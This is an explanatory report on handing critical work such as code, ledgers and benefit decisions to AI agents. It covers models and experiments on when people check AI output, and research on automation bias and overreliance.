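# Handing critical work to AI systems, and whether testing catches their errors

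## What is handed over to AI systems, and how work is checked

An AI system can do work that a person would otherwise do, such as writing a program, reconciling a company's accounts or sorting applications for a benefit. Delegation means giving the system the whole task rather than asking it for advice. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in response to instructions. A model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and lets it carry out a task over many steps. One such agent is Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic sells mainly to programmers. It uses Anthropic's model Claude to read and change a project's files and run the resulting program. The person who gave the instruction may check on it only at the end.

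Verification is any activity meant to find out whether finished work is correct. Delegation makes verification both more necessary and harder. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) explains that people who delegate may lack the expertise or time to review the work, and then have to trust that it contains no errors. According to *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), workers in medicine, finance and law used to do the task themselves and answer for the result, but now an AI system can do the task while the worker is still responsible for the result.

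### Advice, suggestions and whole tasks

A programmer who asks a chatbot why a web page loads slowly is asking for advice. She reads the answer, decides what to do and writes the fix herself. If her editor proposes the next three lines and she presses a key to keep them, she has accepted a suggestion that she didn't write but saw before it went in. She delegates when she tells an agent to make the page load in under a second and returns later to find that it has changed forty files.

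The more of a task a person hands over to an AI system, the less of the result they see before it takes effect. An accountant can ask the system how to treat a prepaid lease, accept the category that bookkeeping software proposes for one invoice, or hand over the whole bank reconciliation at the end of the month. A caseworker in a benefits office can ask which rule covers a claimant with a part-time job, accept a drafted paragraph for a letter, or let the system work through the day's claims and prepare the decisions.

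People who delegate work to AI systems still make some of the decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). One instruction led to around ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. These are a vendor's figures about its own product and depend on an AI model's classifications, but the pattern fits the study's example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. She can't judge the code in a Python script, but she can state exactly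 which reconciliation rules it must enforce, and she notices the unusual case that it gets wrong at the month-end close.

### What makes work critical

Work is critical when an error in it could do serious harm, and more so when the people harmed had no say in the matter or when nobody can undo the harm. A wrong colour on a company's website does little harm, and the company can quickly fix it. An error in the code that charges customers' cards takes money from people outside the company, though the company can refund it. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the harm falls on a claimant who did not choose the software. The office can pay the arrears after an appeal, but it cannot reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

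Whether an error can be undone also depends on when someone notices it. A company can usually recover a double payment to a supplier in the first week, but a year later the supplier may be bankrupt. Whether work is critical depends more on how it is used than on what kind of work it is. The same spreadsheet formula is critical in a hospital's dosing chart but harmless in the budget for an office party.

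### One task from instruction to use

Laban and colleagues test AI models on materials that include the real accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. One task is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. The treasurer of a similar charity might delegate this task to an AI agent.

The first error can be in the instruction. The treasurer's specification, the statement of what the work should do and against which someone can judge it, does not say whether catering at an event counts as food or as events. The agent will choose one, probably without telling her. It may also make errors in the output, such as dropping an entry, copying 200 as 800, or putting a train ticket in the file for equipment.

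The treasurer then checks the work by adding up the new files and comparing the sum with the old total. This catches the dropped entry and the 800, but not the train ticket, because misfiling an expense does not change the total. Accepting wrong work in this way is called a false pass. The gap in the instruction is even harder to catch at this point, because the person checking is often the person who left it.

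Acceptance is a separate step, in which a person decides that the work is good enough to use, whether or not anyone has checked it. The charity then uses the files in a report to a donor who gave money for equipment only. The train ticket is now an escaped error, which is an error that has passed every check and reached use. The donor's auditor may still find it, but by then the charity has made a false statement to an outsider.

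Huang and colleagues put this sequence into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the AI system does the task correctly, *w* the probability that the worker does, and *φ* the probability that the worker's check detects an error if there is one. A worker who detects an error redoes the task by hand. The probability of a correct result is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × *φ* × *w*. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.65 for the AI system and 0.75 for the worker, delegation without a check succeeds 65 percent of the time, which is worse than working by hand. A check that detects every error raises this to about 91 percent, and a check that detects 38 percent of errors is enough to match manual work. The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a checker rejects correct work, so it slightly overstates the benefit of checking. Delegating to a system that is less reliable than the worker can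 still improve results, but the gain then depends entirely on *φ*.

### How programmers check software

Programming has an unusually well-developed routine for checking work, and much of the vocabulary of checking comes from it. An automated test is a program that runs other software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test of software that calculates housing benefit might enter a household with a certain income and compare the amount with one a caseworker worked out by hand. A team's tests for one piece of software are called its test suite. Continuous integration is a service that runs the test suite on every proposed change to the code and reports which tests passed.

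A pull request is a proposed change to shared code. In code review, another person reads it, asks for corrections and approves or rejects it. How carefully they read varies with the day and the size of the change. Once somebody merges the pull request, it becomes part of the shared code, and customers run it after the next release, along with any errors that have escaped detection.

An agent can run tests while it works and open a pull request as a person can. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic tried to measure how often sessions leave this sort of evidence. A session counted as a "verified success" only if a classifier judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript held at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations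 reached this standard 34 percent of the time and people in other occupations 29 percent. The rates of at least partial success, on the classifier's judgement alone, were 89 and 88 percent. The gap between the two measures includes half-finished work and work that the classifier judged successful but that left no hard sign of success. The hard signs also vary in what they prove. A commit, for example, shows that someone kept the code, which could still be wrong.

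### Evaluating a model and checking its work

An evaluation measures how well an AI system does a kind of task, but it cannot serve as a check on the work itself. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built by Laban and colleagues, illustrates why. They gave every job an inverse so that models could be scored without a human marker. For example, a model splits a ledger into files. In a fresh session, it receives the files and is told to merge them by date. A program then compares the content of the merged ledger with the original. Ten such round trips make a workflow of twenty jobs.

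The researchers ran 19 models through documents from 52 fields of work. By the end of the workflow, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the only field where most models kept the documents practically intact. These were frontier models in early 2026 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are out of date for the models now on sale.

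But suppose a later model scores 98 percent, and a benefits office finds that it is equally accurate on the office's own claims. If the office gives it 5,000 claims a month, it should expect about 100 wrong decisions a month. The score doesn't show which decisions are wrong. To find them, someone has to examine the claims, or at least have a way of picking out the doubtful ones.

A model's score on a short test does not necessarily predict how it will do on longer work. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two jobs, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. The test can also miss an error that matters to the user. If the model puts a train ticket in the wrong file, the ticket may return to its original place when the model merges the files by date, and the comparison with the original would then show no error. The treasurer has to look at the files themselves to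 know whether the ticket is in the right one, but finding one ledger correct is only weak evidence that the next will be.

### How much people delegate

Most figures on delegation come from companies that sell AI systems, and they count different things. In April 2026 Google said that AI writes 75 percent of its code. Anthropic stated in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Neither figure measures how much of the code a person read before merging it, and both include code from programmers who accept suggestions line by line as well as from those who delegate whole features. The share of work that Claude leads from end to end under supervision is a narrower measure and comes closer to delegation. Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development this way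 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* (2026).

Ordinary firms are well behind. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Use here includes asking AI for advice. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

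The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, classes a conversation as "directive" when the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the directive share of conversations in Anthropic's chat product as 27 percent in January 2025, 39 percent in August and 32 percent in November. For February 2026, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (Business Data Solutions, 2026), a set of outside notes on the next edition, *Learning curves*, lists 29.4 percent among people who had signed up at least six months before and 38.1 percent among newer users, so the overall share was between the two. Roughly a third of chat use was therefore full delegation, with no steady rise. Longer-standing users may delegate less because they have become more cautious with experience,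 but they also bring different tasks, and, as *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) notes, the data leave out people who gave up on Claude.

The chat figures understate total delegation because people have been moving fully delegated work to agents. The June edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, both in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In Claude Code, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human instruction.

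Much of this work is not programming. The Decoder reports that business operations and text-based work made up about half of all use in an analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, across more than 600,000 organisations. Companies also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, and most of that use is automated. Office and administrative tasks made up 13 percent of traffic through the interface in November 2025. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses are automating email, document processing, customer records and scheduling.

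Anthropic is an extreme case, and its account of its own offices is unusually concrete about checking, though Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. But agents spend around 80 percent of session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), an article on the same study. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026) reports that engineers were committing about five times as much code as six months earlier, and cites the researchers' caution that more code is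 not necessarily better code. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even employees outside the technical departments would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many are instead building tools that monitor the agents for them.

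## When skipping the check is a reasonable choice

For some work, the time spent checking is worth more than the errors it would catch. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming in which he accepted every change the AI system proposed without reading it. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, note that he meant it for throwaway prototypes, where a bug wastes an afternoon. Spending two days reading such a prototype to save that afternoon would be a poor use of a programmer's time. They contrast this with research, where a flawed claim can mislead a whole field.

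A check is also a waste of effort if its result would not change what anyone does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes 74 constructed scenarios in which an AI model could pay to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was cheapest in 32 of them, and in 17 neither of the available tests would have lowered later costs even if it had been free. Most of the models kept buying tests they did not need. These scenarios were built for an experiment, so they cannot show how often checks are unnecessary in an office, but a person similarly has to weigh the time and money a check takes against the harm it is likely to prevent.

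The comparison becomes troublesome when one person does the checking and others bear the harm of an error. A caseworker spends her own time checking an AI system's benefit decision, but if she skips the check and the decision is wrong, the loss falls on the claimant and the office. Economists call this moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example of a student who may rationally leave a group project to the others because they share a grade and the professor cannot see individual effort. Skipping a check can also leave the work of checking to other people. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

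A worker who knows an AI system's exact error rate can still have good reason not to check its output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, may reduce checking further.

### The worker's choice

Huang and colleagues model this situation as two decisions. The worker chooses *d*, the probability that she delegates the task, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking the result, both between 0 and 1. The probability of detecting an error is now a function of her effort, *φ*(*s*). It is zero without effort and rises more and more slowly as effort increases, because the obvious errors turn up first. How steeply it rises depends on her checking ability, *α*.

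Doing the task by hand costs her *C* in time and effort. If she delegates, she pays for the checking, and she pays *C* as well whenever she finds an error and has to redo the task. With *P* as the probability of a correct result, *b* as her benefit from success and *ℓ* as her loss from failure, the value to her is

*b* × *P* − *ℓ* × (1 − *P*) − her costs.

The institution's value has the same form but uses its own benefit and loss, and includes only a fraction *ξ* of the worker's costs. The worker picks *d* and *s* to maximise her own value. The institution judges her by whether the result is right and does not control how she got there.

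For any given checking effort, her value rises or falls in a straight line as *d* goes from 0 to 1. Her best choice is therefore to delegate every time if delegating is worth slightly more to her than working by hand, and never to delegate if it is worth slightly less. A small change in her costs or skills can move her from doing all the work herself to doing none of it. Adding a cost that grows with the square of *d* makes this shift more gradual, with a range in which she delegates some of the work.

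With the default functions in Huang and colleagues' model, workers switch abruptly between doing the work by hand and delegating it. Among workers who delegate, checking effort shrinks gradually to zero as checking ability falls, although the paper describes this change as abrupt too. Checking effort drops suddenly only in an extension where the first bit of effort finds very little or is very burdensome. Code review may often be like that, since a reviewer has to understand what a program does before she can spot anything but the crudest mistake.

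### A worked example

The paper's default parameters are not based on measurements. A correct result is worth 8 to the worker, and a wrong one costs her 6. For the institution, these values are 14 and 12, and it also counts 30 percent of her costs. The accuracies are again 65 percent for the AI system and 75 percent for the worker. Running the AI system costs nothing, checking effort *s* costs the worker *s*, and *φ*(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*). This example assumes that doing the task by hand costs her 2.5. The values that follow are calculated from the paper's formulas.

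If the worker does the task by hand, she gets 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the institution gets 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. If she delegates it and accepts the output without checking, she gets 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, and the institution gets 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9. Unchecked delegation therefore leaves her 1.1 better off and the institution 1.85 worse off.

| Way of working | Correct results | Value to worker | Value to institution |
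|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegated, no check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, checked by a worker with *α* = 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Delegated to an AI system that is 95% accurate, no check | 95% | 7.3 | 12.7 |

Whether she checks depends on what a detected error is worth to her. Redoing the task lowers her payoff by 2.5 but gives her a 75 percent chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, so each detected error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The AI system errs on 35 percent of tasks, so perfect detection is worth 2.8 per task to her. It is worth about 6.6 per task to the institution, so she checks less than the institution would like.

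The first bit of checking effort detects errors at a rate of 2*α* per unit and costs 1 per unit, so it is worthwhile only if 2*α* × 2.8 is greater than 1, which means an *α* above about 0.18. Workers below that threshold do not check at all, and a worker at the threshold would find only about a quarter of the errors even at full effort. A worker with an *α* of 1 puts in an effort of 0.68 and detects 58 percent of the errors. Workers in between also check, but until *α* reaches about 0.37, they catch so few errors that the institution would be better off if they worked by hand.

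The jump also appears when the cost of doing the task by hand changes instead. A worker with very low checking ability does the task herself when that cost is just below 1.4, and the institution gets about 7.1. Just above 1.4, she delegates without checking, and the institution gets 4.9. Two workers with almost the same skills would look very different to a manager who sees only results.

### What happens when the AI system improves

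If the AI system's accuracy rises from 65 to 95 percent, errors become one-seventh as common and the checking threshold rises sevenfold, to 1.25. The worker with an *α* of 1 stops checking. The paper's scale for checking ability ends at 1 in this example, so nobody with her manual cost would check.

This need not be bad for the institution, whose value rises from 8.5 to 12.7. It would prefer her to keep checking with an effort of 0.75, which would catch 60 percent of the remaining errors, but that would raise its value only to about 13.0. The small difference depends on the assumption that the institution loses 12 from each error. If it lost a hundred times as much, the worker would behave in exactly the same way unless she bore some of the extra loss. The model includes harm to a claimant or customer only to the extent that the institution or the worker bears it.

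A modest improvement in the AI system can leave the institution worse off. Consider a faster worker who can do the task by hand at a cost of 1 but is poor at checking, with an *α* of 0.1. When the AI system is 65 percent accurate, she works by hand and the institution gets 7.2. At 70 percent, she starts to delegate without checking, and the institution's value falls to 6.2 because her own work was still more accurate than the system's.

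An employer could encourage checking by increasing what the worker personally gains from success and loses from failure, but this becomes expensive as AI systems improve. In the main example, the gap between success and failure for the worker is 14 (8 plus 6). By the paper's formulas, with an *α* of 1, checking would be worthwhile only if that gap exceeded about 16.7 at 95 percent accuracy, or 70 at 99 percent. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of keeping people from submitting the AI system's output unchecked grows without limit as the system approaches perfection. An employer with a very accurate AI system therefore can't rely on bonuses for good results to keep people checking.

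### Experiments on the cost of checking

If effort and reward drive the decision to check, people should accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or when more depends on the result. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested both predictions in five experiments with 731 participants. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, and a simulated AI system suggested an answer that was right 80 percent of the time. The study measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

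Without an explanation, people overrelied on the AI system more in medium mazes than in easy ones. When the researchers highlighted the system's route on the maze, overreliance fell on the hardest mazes, where tracing a route unaided took the most work, but not on the easy or medium ones. A route written out as "left, up, right" was harder to follow and did not reduce overreliance. In the most extreme version, the route turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw it. In a separate experiment with 114 people, raising the payment from $0.01 to $0.50 per correct maze also reduced overreliance.

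These results fit the model well, but the mazes made checking unusually easy. Whenever the AI system was wrong, its explanation visibly included a path through a wall. Explanations of ordinary AI output often lack such an obvious sign of error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld (2024), who argue that explanations seldom improve joint performance because they do not help people verify the answer. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task itself does not usefully lower *s* or its cost.

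*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) examined rewards more closely. In its model, a person accepts AI advice unless the AI system's chance of being right falls below their own by more than the cost of effort divided by the stakes. The same condition separates doing the work by hand from delegating it unchecked in Huang and colleagues' model. With the numbers from the worked example, the threshold is 0.75 − 2.5/14, or about 0.57, so it is rational for someone who is 75 percent accurate to defer to an AI system that is 65 percent accurate.

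Holstein and colleagues then had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with AI advice, under three payment schemes with the same maximum of £1.80. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence plus a fixed 3-pence bonus for solving an image correctly without accepting the advice. The third could earn a 6-pence bonus on top of the 3 pence, but only on images where the AI system had low confidence. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. The fixed bonus led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy, so employers who pay extra for all independent work may also get less accurate results.

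Money does not always have this effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance among raters who saw the AI model's reasoning and judgements. It did raise unassisted raters' scores from 61.4 to 67.1 percent on items that the model got wrong, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Raters who received only search results and evidence showed no sign of overreliance, with or without the bonus.

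*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that putting money at stake only partly reduced people's reliance on AI advice. Participants answered six questions about obscure details in films, chosen so that the AI advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants could win 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. With money at stake, people asked for AI advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 and answered correctly 16 percent of the time instead of 11. People without access to AI were right about 27 percent of the time. When money was at stake, they declined to answer 41 percent of the questions, compared with 8 percent among people who could consult the AI.

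Effort explains this last difference poorly, because saying "I don't know" takes none. But someone who wrongly believed the advice was reliable would behave this way. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI system that was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the pattern. Effort and rewards clearly influence checking, but they do not explain all of the overreliance in these experiments.

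### Deadlines and employers' demands

A deadline can remove options that the worker would otherwise prefer. In one extension of their model, Huang and colleagues give the worker a fixed budget of time or attention for hand work and checking. With a budget of 0.6, the faster worker described above, whose manual cost is 1, can no longer do a given task by hand. She gains too little from checking to bother with it, so she delegates without a check, and the institution's value for that task drops from 7.2 to 4.9. The limit also hurts a good checker, though less. The worker with an *α* of 1 wants to spend 0.68 on checking but has to stop at 0.6.

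If an employer's instruction to use AI rules out working by hand, it has the same effect as the tight deadline. Huang and colleagues observe that institutions increasingly expect workers to use AI for efficiency, standardisation or lower costs. Requiring more output than anyone could produce by hand amounts to the same instruction, even without any mention of AI. The faster worker then delegates because she has to, and the institution bears most of the loss its rule causes.

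Employers can also encourage checking by paying for it directly. In the worked example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort lowers the model's threshold from about 0.18 to 0.14. However, the employer has to be able to observe the effort. Time spent with a document open is easy to record but proves little, and Holstein and colleagues' fixed bonus shows how readily people adapt to whatever earns the money. Reducing the effort and expense of checking avoids this problem. Some of the obstacles have nothing to do with the worker's diligence. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists unreliable internet connections, paywalled journals, scarce local reference sources and the price of mobile data among the things that make an AI system's answers hard to verify.

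### Objections to the model

The basic model gives the AI system the same accuracy on every task, but real systems do well on some tasks and badly on others. Huang and colleagues address this in an extension where difficulty varies. As tasks get harder, the AI system's accuracy falls from 100 to 30 percent, the worker's falls from 100 to 50 percent, and both checking and hand work take more effort. Some workers still benefit the institution by delegating, and others still harm it. Working through the extension's formulas shows that a worker with the same efficiency as in the main example and an *α* of 0.3 would check tasks of middling difficulty but neither the easiest, where errors are rare, nor the hardest, where redoing the work takes a lot of effort and often fails. This pattern is unwelcome in critical work because the hardest tasks contain the most errors. The extension still assumes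 that the worker can tell how hard a task is before she decides.

Workers also seldom know an AI system's error rate. In another extension of the model, the worker acts on a mistaken belief about it. If the faster worker thinks the system is 70 percent accurate when the true figure is 65, she stops working by hand, and the institution's value falls from 7.2 to 4.9. A worker who underestimates the system delegates too little, and some of the gains from delegation are lost. This answers part of the objection, but the mistaken belief is an input to the model, which doesn't cover where the belief comes from or whether experience would correct it.

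The model's figures are hard to measure in real work. Huang and colleagues show how one might do it, using a clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The AI system alone was right on all 14 possible findings in 36.8 percent of cases, the clinician alone in 44.7 percent, and the clinician with AI in 39.5 percent. From these readings they infer that the clinician detected about 9 percent of the AI system's errors and spent about 107 seconds checking each case, compared with 172.5 seconds for an unaided reading. But the clinician took longer with the AI system than without it, and the researchers arrived at 107 seconds by subtracting time they attribute to using the software. They also excluded cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because the model does not account for them. They present the exercise as an illustration and do not claim that it confirms the model.

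None of the extensions covers a worker who handles many tasks. One allows several rounds of checking, but only on a single task. In practice, a caseworker who checks one benefit claim also learns something about later claims, and a worker who never checks may lose the ability to do so. The model leaves out both effects, so it probably understates the value of checking, especially when an AI system is new to an office and nobody yet knows where it fails.

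The worker in the model also has no colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of users who influence one another. Overreliance rose and checking collapsed when users could see others using AI output unchecked, but almost everyone ended up checking when checking was highly visible. Reducing the effort of checking did not reduce the damage from overreliance in that comparison, although that effort was one of the strongest influences on overreliance in the conditions most prone to it. The simulation keeps the AI system's quality constant and simplifies checking, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real offices. But it gives a manager a reason to let people see their colleagues checking, which costs less than a bonus.

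## Why people trust AI output more than it deserves

A worker who overestimates an AI system checks too little, even if she perfectly weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. Psychologists studied such overestimates decades before language models existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and an operator who no longer does the job by hand slowly loses the skill needed to take over.

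In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants monitored the flight less well than those who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted the aid.

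### Bias, complacency, offloading and surrender

Automation bias covers both errors in the flight experiment, missing what the system does not report and acting on what it reports wrongly. Complacency means watching a system less closely because it is usually right, as when a programmer starts approving an agent's requests without reading them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Both experts and novices showed automation bias, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

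Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool while remaining responsible for the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the calculator as an example of offloading, since it does the arithmetic while the person still directs the reasoning. The software engineer Addy Osmani applies the distinction to programming in *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), where he writes that a programmer who surrenders feels there is nothing left to check.

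All four can happen to the charity treasurer who delegates her ledger. She offloads when she lets the agent do the adding but decides for herself whether the total makes sense. She becomes complacent if, after a year of clean ledgers, she no longer opens the files. She shows automation bias if the agent files a train ticket under equipment and she relies on the file name even though the ticket is in front of her. She surrenders if a donor asks whether the charity spent the money properly and she relies only on the agent's reasoning but says yes as confidently as if she had worked it out herself.

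Shaw and Nave regard surrender as broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. The difference is hard to observe, since someone who accepts a wrong answer makes the same visible error whether she weighed it badly or not at all. Shaw and Nave's experiments mainly record which answers people accepted and how confident they were.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

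Across the three experiments, 1,372 participants each answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

The survey page included a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short justification. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

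Some sources say that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 73 percent of the time, rather than 80. The lower figure pools all three experiments, including participants who worked under time pressure or for money, while the 80 percent comes from the first experiment alone. Both figures count only the questions on which the participant opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 53 percent of the questions where the chatbot was wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all the questions it got wrong.

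Even that share overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of those who "surrendered" would have made the same error unaided. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got 54 percent of the questions wrong. Comparing how many questions people got right avoids this problem.

| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
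|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the chatbot's wrong answers lowered participants' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and its correct answers raised it by 25. Participants with the chatbot got about 51 percent right on average, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. Average self-rated confidence was 77 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65 without it. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

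In the third experiment, people in one group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious in general. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even after feedback that could have taught them how often the chatbot failed. Averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, they did no better with it than without it (63 versus 64 percent). Because the same group received both pay and feedback, it is unclear which helped.

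In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced accuracy with the chatbot from 52 to 39 percent. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong replaced its answer with the right one about 20 percent of the time, but only 6 percent of the time under the limit. Those who said they trusted AI more accepted more wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test accepted fewer.

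### Recruiters with a better AI system

People may do worse with a more reliable system if they watch it less closely. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found this in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their résumés, and some had recommendations from a better AI system than others. The recruiters with the better system judged the applicants less accurately. Those with the weaker one spent more time on the résumés and were less inclined to just pick the candidate it recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. As in Huang and colleagues' model, a large enough improvement in the system would make up for the reduced checking, but a small one may not.

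### Whether trust carries over between tasks

Many people now use one AI system for several kinds of work, and it may be much better at some than at others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether trust from one kind of task affects trust in the next. The study's 240 participants each worked through ten grammar checks, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in random order. For each one, they chose to answer alone or let the AI system answer. The system's answers were scripted to be right on 30 percent of the grammar checks, 60 percent of the travel problems and 90 percent of the picture questions. Participants saw the correct answer after every decision and then estimated how likely the system was to be right next time.

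Someone who ended one task with an estimate of the system's accuracy 10 points higher than another participant's began the next, unrelated task about 3 points higher. Part of this could be because some people are optimistic about machines in every task. But the system's actual accuracy in the earlier task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out what participants had said they believed. Since the order of tasks was random, experience with one task seems to change expectations about another.

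Biswas and colleagues take no carry-over at all as the rational standard, which is rather strict. Someone who knows nothing about an AI system can reasonably learn something about its general quality from one task. The slow correction afterwards is a clearer error. They compared each participant with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. After the *t*-th answer in a task, the ideal learner's estimate changes by

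(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*),

where *f* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the estimate before it, and *n* is the number of earlier answers that the learner's starting belief is worth. A learner who starts at 70 percent with a belief worth ten answers should drop to about 64 percent after one error. Participants moved about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them at about 67 percent.

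Their estimates then strongly influenced whether they delegated, although people who were confident in their own ability delegated less. Initial estimates were about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher also started with slightly higher estimates.

The experiment did not include programming tasks, but the same thing could happen there. A programmer whose AI system has written working code for months may ask it to interpret a software licence and at first expect too much of it. In the experiment, she would have seen the right answer within seconds and corrected her estimate, though only halfway. With a real licence, she may not discover a misreading for years, and until then she has no feedback to correct her estimate. Carry-over can also make people trust a system too little, as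 when its poor grammar checks put them off using it for work it does well.

### Why delegation can feel faster than it is

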